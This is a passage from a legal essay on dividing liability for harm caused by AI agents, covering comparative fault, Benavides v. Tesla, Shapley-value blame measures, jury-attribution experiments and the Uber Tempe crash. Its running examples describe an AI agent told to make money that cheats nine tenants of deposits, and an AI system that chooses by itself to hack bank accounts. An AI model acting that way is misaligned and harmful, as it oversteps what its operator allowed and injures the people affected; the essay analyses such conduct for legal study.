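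It would be hard to copy this for every AI agent. Driving is a single activity with detailed rules, and the Act can require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. No comparable test exists for an agent told to make money. The approach could still work for particular powers, such as collecting money from strangers. A payment service could refuse to let an agent do this until a named company had agreed to repay anyone the agent cheated. The woman's agent could still have compared prices and answered emails, but it could not have taken deposits from the nine people until a company had agreed to repay them.

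## Dividing responsibility into shares

If no company has agreed in advance to repay the nine people, a court could find both the woman and the company that built her agent liable. It would then have to decide how much of the $7,200 each should pay. US juries usually do this by choosing percentages. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for calculating shares, but most of these don't measure what juries weigh.

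### Comparative fault

For much of the twentieth century, most US states barred people from recovering damages if their own carelessness had contributed to their injuries. Nearly all states now use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and an injured person's damages fall by her own percentage. If a jury found one of the nine tenants 10% responsible because she paid without asking to see the flat, she could recover at most $720 of her $800. In most states she would recover nothing if her share exceeded about half.

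The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, tells juries to consider the nature of each party's conduct and the strength of its causal link to the damage. The Restatement of Torts adds what each party knew about the risk, whether they were indifferent to it and whether they intended the harm. English judges consider both blame and causal importance.

None of these rules specifies how much weight to give blame or causation. One jury could assign the woman 60% because she gave a vague order and then ignored her agent for a weekend, while another could assign her 40% because the company knew far more about how its agents behave. Both verdicts would be defensible, and appeal courts rarely replace a jury's percentages with their own.

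### When one party cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the liable parties, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider whether joint and several liability implies that each party is fully to blame. They think it more reasonable to conclude that legal liability depends partly on factors other than blame.

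Suppose a jury finds the woman 60% responsible, the company 30% and the nine people 10%. The woman spent the deposits before the payment company could freeze her account, and she has no other money.

| Rule | Company pays | The nine people bear |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2,160 | $5,040 |
| Joint and several liability | $6,480 | $720 |
| Reallocation of the woman's share | $5,400 | $1,800 |

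The Uniform Comparative Fault Act's compromise is to reallocate the share of a party who cannot pay among everyone else at fault, including the victims, in proportion to their own shares. Here the company's share is three times the victims', so the company takes on three-quarters of the woman's $4,320.

US states use different rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but several liability to pain and suffering. Some states make a defendant jointly liable only if its share passes a threshold. England generally keeps joint and several liability, and so does the EU's revised Product Liability Directive for companies liable for the same damage.

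Under joint and several liability, a company with 5% of the responsibility may have to pay for the whole loss because it is the only responsible party with money. This is the usual objection to the rule, and in disputes about AI agents that company will often be the developer. It still seems fairer to put the risk of an insolvent operator on a company whose carelessness helped cause the whole loss than on victims who may have done nothing wrong, especially as the company can require its customers to carry insurance.

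### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a death between a driver and the company that made his car's driver-assistance system. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, and then overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. At 62 miles per hour, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

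McGee admitted he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again.

There was also evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on this road. Tesla had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting his access.

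The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. The jury still assigned him a share because the Florida Supreme Court decided in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993) that juries must consider everyone at fault, whether or not they are defendants.

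Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports a $329 million verdict, made up of $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owes only 33% of the compensation. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists that share as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. With the punitive damages, Tesla's total is about $243 million. Under joint and several liability, it could have owed the full $129 million in compensation, less a credit for McGee's settlement.

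The result would have been very different if McGee himself had been the one injured. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. The manufacturer can therefore owe a large sum or nothing for the same defect, depending on who was hurt.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against Tesla, a cap of about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensation would be $387 million, so the division of responsibility could affect the punitive damages too. Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public in February 2026, concluding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims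 Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla, and its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that three features the victims said the car should have had were not standard in 2019: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability in such cases died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

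Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that punitive damages are unavailable when someone else bears most of the fault. This treats Tesla's 33% share as a measure of how badly it behaved, but the figure only compares Tesla with McGee. A company can behave very badly and still have the smaller share if someone else behaved worse. If McGee had been drunk as well as distracted, the jury might have given Tesla 15% for the same conduct.

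The victims also presented their case entirely under strict liability, so the jury had to compare a driver's carelessness with a product's defect, which have no common unit. The jury's $200 million punitive award suggests that it did think Tesla's conduct was seriously wrong, since Florida allows such awards only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

### Calculating causal shares

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of degrees of causation. Their "degree of responsibility" is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one being assessed. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

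Suppose 11 people vote unanimously for a proposal. Five other people would have to switch sides before any one person's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority would have had a degree of 1.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. To apply it to a harm, an investigator imagines adding the contributions one at a time in every possible order. In each order, the investigator assigns the whole harm to the contribution whose addition makes it occur. A contribution's Shapley share is the fraction of orders in which it is assigned the harm.

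In a hypothetical case, an operator gives two AI agents the right to publish on a website. Both agents write the same defamatory text and submit it at the same moment, and either submission alone would have published it. The operator's grant of publishing rights is *O*, and the agents' submissions are *X* and *Y*.

| Order | Contribution that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| *O*, *X*, *Y* | *X* |
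| *O*, *Y*, *X* | *Y* |
| *X*, *O*, *Y* | *O* |
| *X*, *Y*, *O* | *O* |
| *Y*, *O*, *X* | *O* |
| *Y*, *X*, *O* | *O* |

The publishing rights complete the harm in four of the six orders, so their Shapley share is 2/3. Each agent's share is 1/6. The other measures give different results:

| Measure | *O* | *X* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Yes | No | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
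| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The but-for test identifies only the publishing rights as a cause, because without one agent the other would still have published the text. A contribution's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change to make it decisive. The publishing rights were already decisive, so their degree is 1. For either agent, only the other's submission would have to change, so each has a degree of 1/2. These degrees add up to 2, so they cannot serve as shares of damages. A contribution's Shapley share is the average difference it makes to the harm across all the orders in which the contributions could be added, and these shares always add up to the whole harm.

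In general, if there are *n* contributions and *v*(*S*) is 1 when the contributions in a set *S* are enough for the harm and 0 when they are not, the Shapley share of contribution *i* is

Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! (*n* − |*S*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that contains *i*, and |*S*| is the number of contributions in the set. For *X*, the only set that makes a difference is {*O*, *X*}, which gives (1! × 1!)/3! = 1/6.

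Friedenberg and Halpern recommend the Shapley value for dividing blame because it is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, renaming the parties must not change their shares, and if a party adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must not be smaller. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to injuries that several people cause in sequence and found that it matched some court decisions well.

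### Why none of these numbers measures fault

The calculation leaves out what the operator knew and what a careful person would have done. It would be the same whether she had tested both agents for months before giving them publishing rights or had ignored three warnings that they invented scandals. The verdict in *Benavides* implies that the crash required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's defective design. McGee and Tesla would then each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 50%. The jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla because it was also judging their conduct.

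Shapley shares also depend on whom the investigator includes. Suppose the investigator adds the company that hosts the website, without which nobody could have published the text. The operator's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, even though the operator has done nothing differently. The host's share is also 5/12, and each agent's share is 1/12. Defendants would therefore have a reason to want more parties included. The but-for test and the degree of responsibility would give the operator the same result with or without the host.

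Adding more agents has the opposite effect. If ten agents had all submitted the text, the operator's share would be 10/11. That share would be the same even if nine of the agents belonged to someone else, so it would not be a sensible penalty for running so many.

The Shapley value can give the same share to a party that did the harm and one that only tried to, though a court would want to distinguish them. If *X* published the text on Monday and *Y* tried on Tuesday but found it already online, their shares would still be 1/6 each, because either submission was sufficient. Chockler and Halpern's measure can give *X* a degree of 1 and *Y* a degree of 0, because *Y* came too late to be a cause.

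These measures could still help a jury with the causal part of its task. A juror who thinks three parties must each be a third responsible could learn from the table that one contribution was indispensable and the other two were interchangeable. But the jury should see how the result changes with the list of contributors, and it should not treat the result as a verdict.

### Adding beliefs and costs

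Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which takes account of what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle contains a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each believed there was a one in ten chance that his shot would kill.

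Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner went further in 2018 by including the cost of behaving differently. They compare what someone did with each available alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was than it would have been under the alternative, and *N* controls how strongly cost counts as an excuse. An alternative that costs no more than the original action has an extra cost of 0. The person's blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

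The invented replay results from the rental case illustrate this. A narrower instruction would have reduced the chance of fraud from 15% to 1% at almost no cost, so the woman's blameworthiness is about 0.14. The ownership check would have reduced it only to 9%, a drop of 0.06. If the check cost a quarter of *N*, the company's blameworthiness would be 0.06 × 0.75, or 0.045.

This measure is closer to fault than the purely causal measures are, because it considers what each party could reasonably have done. But someone has to choose *N* and decide whose beliefs to use. A company's lawyers would choose a low *N*. On beliefs, Friedenberg and Halpern mention a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely. He is still blameworthy if the calculation uses the beliefs he ought to have had, but most of the argument about whether he was at fault is about what he ought to have believed.

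### Blame that belongs to a group

Friedenberg and Halpern extended the blameworthiness formula because it can assign almost no blame to anyone in a group that has plainly done wrong. In one of their examples, 100 people fish in a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each person correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too. If one person had held back, almost nothing would have changed, so the formula gives each of them a blameworthiness close to 0.

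Their solution first assesses the whole group by comparing what happened with what the members could have achieved by coordinating. It then reduces the group's blameworthiness according to how hard coordinating would have been. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, the group is very blameworthy. If no two of them spoke the same language, it is much less blameworthy. The Shapley value is then used to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

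The same reasoning would apply to the three operators whose AI agents together crashed the letting site. An investigator should ask whether the operators could have coordinated, for example by obeying a limit the site had published.

In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote against it. One of the five believes that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, which the example leaves undefined, and her blameworthiness is about 0.073. Another has the same beliefs except that her cost is 500, and her blameworthiness is about 0.120. Assigning less blame when the cost is higher is reasonable if the cost is a threat to someone's safety. It is less reasonable if the cost is lost profit, because a company would then be less to blame for skipping a safety check the more money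 it made by skipping it. Friedenberg and Halpern allow society's view of the costs to replace the individual's, which could solve this, but a court would have to decide which costs count.

They also acknowledge that their definition omits how far each party departed from legal norms. Another objection comes from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that some collective responsibility cannot be divided at all. He compared it to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a definite share. Cooper may be right about moral blame, but a court that awards $7,200 against two parties still has to decide how much each pays.

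### Errors by a person and an AI system working together

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) reject the Shapley value for dividing responsibility because it can blame whoever contributes most to a task. They consider systems in which an AI model makes the decisions it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. For each error, they ask whether a person working alone would also have made it.

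| Would a person alone have made the error? | Did the AI model flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI model and the designer of the flagging system |
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI model and the designer of the flagging system |

Qi and colleagues tested this rule on chest X-rays. A simple neural network decided whether each patient had pneumonia and flagged uncertain cases. A person alone would have avoided 73 of the 158 errors. A person would also have made the other 85, of which the network had flagged only two. The rule therefore assigns two errors to the person and 156 to the network and the designer.

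The test used a stronger neural network in place of a human doctor, so "a person would also have made this error" means only that the stronger network made it. A real doctor might have caught many of those 83 unflagged errors, or missed some of the 73.

The rule for those 83 errors is also questionable. Flagging them would have changed nothing, because the substitute doctor would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues accept this, but argue that an AI model should always assess whether human help could reduce the chance of error. That is a good design standard, and it is reasonable to criticise a designer who ignores it, but it doesn't justify making the designer pay, since tort law requires carelessness to have caused the harm. The rule is also hard on doctors, because it holds them responsible for flagged errors that a doctor was bound to make.

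A hospital could still use the classification to decide whether to improve the model, the flagging threshold or its doctors' training. But the classification does not give percentage shares, and it includes the AI model among the responsible parties without determining who should pay on its behalf.

### The agent's own share

An AI agent cannot appear on a verdict form, but jurors may still feel that it was most at fault. They might, for example, want to assign 50% to the woman's agent, 30% to her as the operator and 20% to the company as the developer. Someone else would then have to bear the agent's half of the $7,200.

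| What happens to the agent's 50% | Operator | Developer | Operator pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victims bear it | 30% | 20% | $2,160 | $1,440 | $3,600 |
| The parties split it in proportion | 60% | 40% | $4,320 | $2,880 | $0 |
| The developer takes it | 30% | 70% | $2,160 | $5,040 | $0 |
| The operator takes it | 80% | 20% | $5,760 | $1,440 | $0 |

The operator's payment ranges from $2,160 to $5,760 even though the jury's view of her conduct stays the same. In a state where only defendants with more than half the responsibility are jointly liable, the choice would also determine who has to cover the other's share.

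Leaving the agent's share with the victims is the worst option. Both defendants would have a reason to exaggerate the agent's independence, and they would pay less if they built and used more independent agents. In California, the ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy should prevent this.

Splitting the agent's share in proportion to the other two has the advantage that nobody needs to estimate it. If the jury thought the agent was 80% responsible, the woman 12% and the company 8%, the result would still be 60% and 40%. A judge could get the same result by telling jurors to divide 100% between the woman and the company. But a proportional split can turn a small difference into a large one. If the agent's share were 97%, the woman's 2% and the company's 1%, she would pay twice as much as the company because of one percentage point that the jury could not have measured.

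It also assumes that whoever was more careless overall had more to do with the agent's choice. The woman might have been careless mainly in ignoring angry emails, while the company had trained the agent to pursue money by any means. Most of the agent's share should then go to the company. If she had switched off a safeguard that would have stopped the fraud, most of the share should go to her. Placing the whole share on one party makes sense only when a court has such a reason, or a rule that makes that party stand in for the agent.

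### What courts do with other missing parties

Courts already deal with people who share the fault but cannot be sued, most commonly employers. In most US states, a worker hurt by a defective machine cannot sue his employer for carelessness, because he receives workers' compensation instead. He can sue the machine's manufacturer, which will say that the employer was partly to blame.

Florida's Supreme Court ruled in *Allied-Signal v. Fox* (1993) that the jury should assign the employer a share of the fault, so the manufacturer pays less and the worker bears the difference. In *Ridings v. Ralph M. Parsons Co.* (1996), Tennessee's Supreme Court told juries to leave the employer out, so the other parties take on its share. The Florida rule is easier to defend when applied to employers than it would be for AI agents, because the worker has already received some money through his employer's insurance.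 The nine people have received nothing on the agent's behalf, so Tennessee's approach fits them better.

An insolvent party is a less exact comparison. A court can hold an insolvent person liable and order them to pay if they ever have the money, but an AI agent will never owe anything. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, careless victims would also bear part of an insolvent party's share. If that rule applied to an AI agent, a tenant who paid without viewing the flat would be responsible for part of the agent's decision to cheat her.

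A closer comparison is a landlord who leaves a building's front door broken and a burglar who comes in and attacks a tenant. Under the Restatement of Torts, someone who fails to protect a victim from the particular risk of a deliberate wrong may have to pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The woman and the company both failed to guard against the risk that the agent would cheat someone. Under this approach, the nine people could collect up to 80% from her or up to 70% from the company, but no more than $7,200 in total.

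If the woman had no money, the company would pay $5,040 and the nine people would lose $2,160. This seems a reasonable compromise where a state has abolished joint and several liability, because neither defendant has to pay for the other's carelessness but both are liable for the agent's conduct. If both could pay, the court would still have to divide the agent's share between them, perhaps by asking which of them had more control over the kind of choice the agent made.

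### Agents from several developers

A coordinating agent can now divide a task and pass parts of it to agents that other companies built. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that current rules assume one identifiable agent and do not cover such teams well. Suppose the woman's agent had hired one company's agent to write adverts and another's to collect payments. No person would have chosen that combination, and the woman might not know the other two agents existed.

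Product liability normally holds the company that assembles a product responsible for its choice of parts. Srinivasan points out that the coordinating agent selected these parts during the task, so its developer never chose them. Dividing fault among the three developers would also require a record of what each agent sent to the next. Srinivasan therefore proposes that regulators require a log of every handover, with a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer.

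Srinivasan suggests three ways to allocate liability but does not choose between them:

- joint and several liability for all the developers
- a share for each developer in proportion to its fault
- a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible, unless it proves otherwise

Joint and several liability would protect victims best, but a small company whose payment tool worked as intended should not have to pay merely because a fraudulent agent used it. Each developer should be liable only if its own product was defective or it acted carelessly. The EU's directive already works this way for the injuries and damage it covers. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company that supplied software for its product.

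Proportional fault is the most accurate rule when the logs are complete, but when they are incomplete it is the least useful, and the presumption would work better. The coordinating agent's developer decides which outside agents its product may use, and having to pay whenever it cannot show what went wrong gives it a strong reason to refuse any that do not keep logs. But the presumption should not apply when operators connect the agents themselves. If the woman had connected the three agents herself, the coordinating agent's developer would have had no say over the other two, and her decision to combine them would count toward her share.

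## Checking the verdict for known biases in blame

No formula measures fault, so dividing responsibility between the woman and the company requires judgment. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgments when an AI system contributes to the harm. People respond to facts that should matter, such as who chose the crime, but also to facts that should not, such as how many parts the software has.

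Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story very like the rental case. A user, Henry Brown, asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Fifty people in the United Kingdom and the United States rated both Henry and the system from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the system 80.4 for causing the loss and Henry 42.2. They also blamed the system more (78.4 against 45) and thought it better able to foresee the loss (67.9 against 38.1).

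Both are causes under the but-for test, because Henry's request triggered the hacking. Participants apparently used a narrower idea of cause. When they explained their ratings, 26% of their answers mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a rule.

### Who chose the crime

About 160 other people then read one of three versions of the story.

| What Henry did | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI |
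|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI system to hack a bank | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Told it to make money | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign | 48.1 | 78.2 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the hacking, so people seem to distinguish naturally between a goal and a means, as patent law does. But only the version in which Henry orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user", and that label may explain some of the difference.

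The last row of the table is more worrying, because participants blamed Henry almost exactly as much when he had asked for nothing as when he had ordered the AI system to make money. In the last-row version, the system inferred from his remark that money would bring it influence, and chose both the goal and the crime. Participants also thought him about equally able to foresee the loss in both versions. Tort law's foreseeability test would probably distinguish the two cases, but a jury that followed its instincts might hold someone who said "make money" and someone who said "answer my emails" equally responsible.

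### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado next reversed the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank himself. Comparing these 160 participants with the earlier groups shows how much people blame a human and an AI system for doing the same thing.

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carried it out under orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
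| Set only the goal of making money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose the hacking and carried it out | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human gets at least 20 points more in every role. This isn't necessarily a bias, because Henry knows that hacking is a crime and the threat of prison might deter him. The gap is widest for carrying out an order, probably because people assume that a machine has to obey. That assumption is partly wrong, since AI companies train their models to refuse such orders. A juror who thinks a machine has to obey might overlook a developer whose safeguards had failed.

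### Adding the developer and dividing the software

In another experiment, the story also included the AI system's developer. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests, and Henry had gone grocery shopping although the developer expected users to watch the system. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2, the AI system's at 68.5 and Henry's at 36.4.

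Henry's rating had been 49.7 when no developer appeared, so it fell by 13 points even though his conduct was now worse. The AI system's ratings did not change significantly. Participants seem to have moved blame from one human to another.

In the scenario where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found in tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Henry's blame at 87.5, the developer's at 77.8 and the AI system's at 49.2. They therefore blamed the developer about as much for never looking for a danger as for finding one and ignoring it. The law usually treats ignoring a known danger as worse, and punitive damages can depend on whether the developer knew.

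The last experiment divided the AI system into a language model, which planned the hacking, and agent software, which carried it out. Real agents have these parts, so the division only described the same system in more detail. When Henry asked for money, his blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, while the language model received 69.9 and the agent software 79.3. If a juror converted these ratings into percentages, Henry's share would drop from 40% to 16%. The division made no significant difference when he had ordered the hacking.

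These comparisons are between separately recruited groups, and the stories differ in small ways (only some mention Henry's political campaign), so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. A lawyer for the woman would still have good reason to describe her agent one component at a time.

### Experiments with other results

Other researchers have found different patterns, several of which Carro and Lagnado review. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, and later Mei and colleagues, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado found similar ratings for humans and AI systems in a mental health setting. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision.

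*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) examined blame for accidents in cars where one driver, human or machine, can override the other. In one story, the brakes fail and the human driver stays in his lane, where a man is walking, although the next lane is empty. The software could steer around the man but doesn't. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

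Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. When Henry is compared with the AI system in a single event, a difference in blame could come from what each of them is or from what each of them did. Stuart and Kneer compared a human and a robot in the same role, and the robot got less blame, as the machine did in Carro and Lagnado's role swap. The number of mistakes also matters. Henry's request was vague but innocent, whereas Hank and his car both failed to avoid the man.

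People's beliefs about the AI also affect how they assign blame. In a study by Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, participants who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. This fits the earlier finding that people hold someone more responsible when they think her AI teammate has little autonomy. A company could therefore affect how much its customers are blamed by giving its agent a name and a friendly voice, even though these features are unrelated to how carefully the customers used it.

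### What popular judgment can show

Ordinary people's judgments matter to courts because they make up juries and the law often relies on common sense to pick out a cause. Experiments can help predict verdicts and show which facts distort them. They can also point to something a theory has left out. For instance, participants' strong reaction to the developer is a reason to doubt any rule that covers only the user and the machine.

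Carro and Lagnado suggest that their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI system chooses the crime. But a survey measures whom people blame, and Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, so the results cannot refute it.

Inconsistent answers are more informative because they show that at least one answer is wrong. If Henry's conduct is the same, he cannot deserve 50 points of blame when the AI system is a single thing and 28 when it is two things. The experiment can't show which rating is wrong, however.

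### The moral crumple zone

Participants in these experiments learned what every party had done before they judged anyone. But after a real accident, the public often hears first about the person at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

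One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes.

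Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. Lowering the nose would have saved them, and Elish accepts that they should have known this. But the stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and started again whenever a pilot lowered it, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

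Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a widely reported accident.

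*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and that a failure to intervene is the most obvious cause to an onlooker. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly predicts that if a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be taken together, and the nurse whose job is to check it misses the error, people will blame her and not the chatbot.

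### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied the recordings and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact.

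The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had not designed the system to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Its replacement software did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and Uber relied on Vasquez to do so. Streetsblog notes that five months before the crash, the company had cut test drivers from two per car to one.

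The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing where there was no crosswalk; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

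Vasquez was therefore at fault and not merely a scapegoat. But the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that comes from trusting a machine that usually works, so Uber should have planned for it. Uber could also have made the car safer. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

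Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but only the driver was convicted. In *Benavides*, jurors heard about the conduct of both the driver and the carmaker, and assigned a third of the responsibility to the carmaker.

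The NTSB names a "probable cause" to help prevent future crashes, not to assign blame, and US law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. The cause it names may not be the factor that deserves the most blame, though it is easy to misread it that way.

### What human reviewers can catch

People are bad at watching a reliable machine and then reacting within seconds. Elish cites research in which pilots paid less attention as automation increased, and the skills they stopped using faded. Google gave up on a car that would drive itself in all but the hardest situations, because it could not find a reasonable way to hand control back to a person.

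Warnings help less than expected because many of them need no response. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point to intensive care units, where staff grow tired of alarms because so many need no response, and to banks, where fraud detection systems flag many honest payments.

The same thing happens when mistakes are rare. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions, and a reviewer wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. Even if he catches every mistake, about 10 of every 11 actions he stops will have been harmless. His employer may well tell him to stop fewer actions.

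Some reviewers have no means of checking what they approve. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns teams of people and robots in emergencies, describes an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category that he could not check. His approval makes him answerable for the decision but does not make it safer.

### Measuring a person's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to decisions made with an automated system. If *Y* is the system's recommendation and *Z* is the final decision, the human share in the simplest case is

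*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the decision, or how uncertain an observer would be about it beforehand. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. The person's share is 0 if she always follows the system, since no uncertainty then remains, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict her decision.

A reviewer's share can be much larger than the proportion of recommendations she rejects. Suppose an agent recommends approving half of all payments and rejecting the rest. If the reviewer overrules 10% of each kind of recommendation, her share is 47%. If she overrules 1% of each, it is 8%.

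Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to a human operator. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational, had some information of her own and knew how accurate the system was. When the system was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, her share fell below 20%, even though she made every final decision. When the two were equally good, her share ranged from about 40% to 80% and was higher when both were poor.

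It made no difference in this model whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only veto it. But the model ignores how much time she has to decide, so the difference could matter a great deal in practice.

In laboratory tests, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that the model predicted both how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants much worse at the task than the system, who relied on it too little. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make decisions worse.

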